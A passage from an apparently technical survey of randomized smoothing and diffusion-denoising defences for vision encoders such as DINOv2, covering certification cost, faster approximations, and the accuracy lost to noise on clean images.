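Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. At that rate, the 50,000 pictures of a standard test set would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, a figure that *RRISE* (2026) also cites. Diffusion denoising adds more time. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. Their 10,000 noisy copies would take about four hours if that time is for each copy, or about eight minutes if it is for each batch.

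Answering without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, the 2019 classifier took 0.15 seconds, but it declined to answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can also force it to decline by bringing the vote close to a tie, using a change slightly smaller than the certified radius.

Several papers try to reduce the cost:

- Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough with little loss. The sampling ceiling gives some idea why, since reducing 100,000 copies to 1,000 lowers it only from 3.8σ to about 2.5σ.
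- *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote and calibrates it once on other pictures. Calibration of this kind normally assumes that new pictures resemble the old ones, which an attacker's may not.
- *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) is nearly ten times faster because it uses a linear approximation of the network. Its certificates are only as reliable as that approximation.

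*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% risk of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. Its certificates are certain because it limits how quickly the network's output can change, but this requires a specially designed and trained network. For a frozen encoder, the small certified radius is a much bigger limitation than the 0.1% risk.

### What does the noise cost on clean pictures?

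In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov and colleagues measured how diffusion denoising affects DINOv2 on several tasks. They used one noisy copy of each picture and calculated no certificates. On the diffusion model's standard schedule, their light setting corresponds to a noise level σ of about 0.02 and their heavy setting to about 1.0, the highest level in the 2022 certification experiment.

| Measure on clean pictures | No defence | Light noise | Heavy noise |
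|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 94.9% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| Segmentation | 79.3% | 79.0% | 61.3% |
| Retrieval | 84.5% | 83.8% | 62.0% |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Similarity to the original embedding (classification pictures) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Larger versions of DINOv2 lost about as much under heavy noise. In one example, denoising removed a boat from the picture, and the segmentation map was empty.

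Light noise does almost no harm but gives little protection. Classification accuracy was 46.3% under PGD and 2.2% under SIA, even though neither attack took the denoiser into account. With 10,000 copies, noise this light could never certify a radius above about 0.07.

The similarities in the table give a rough estimate of the guarantee that an off-the-shelf denoiser could provide for DINOv2. With 0.60 as m and σ = 1.0, Xia and colleagues' formula gives a radius of about 0.17 within which the similarity to the clean embedding stays above 0.5. With light noise, the radius is about 0.04. The larger radius is only about 1.4% of the perturbation size of 12.2 that a budget of 8/255 allows.
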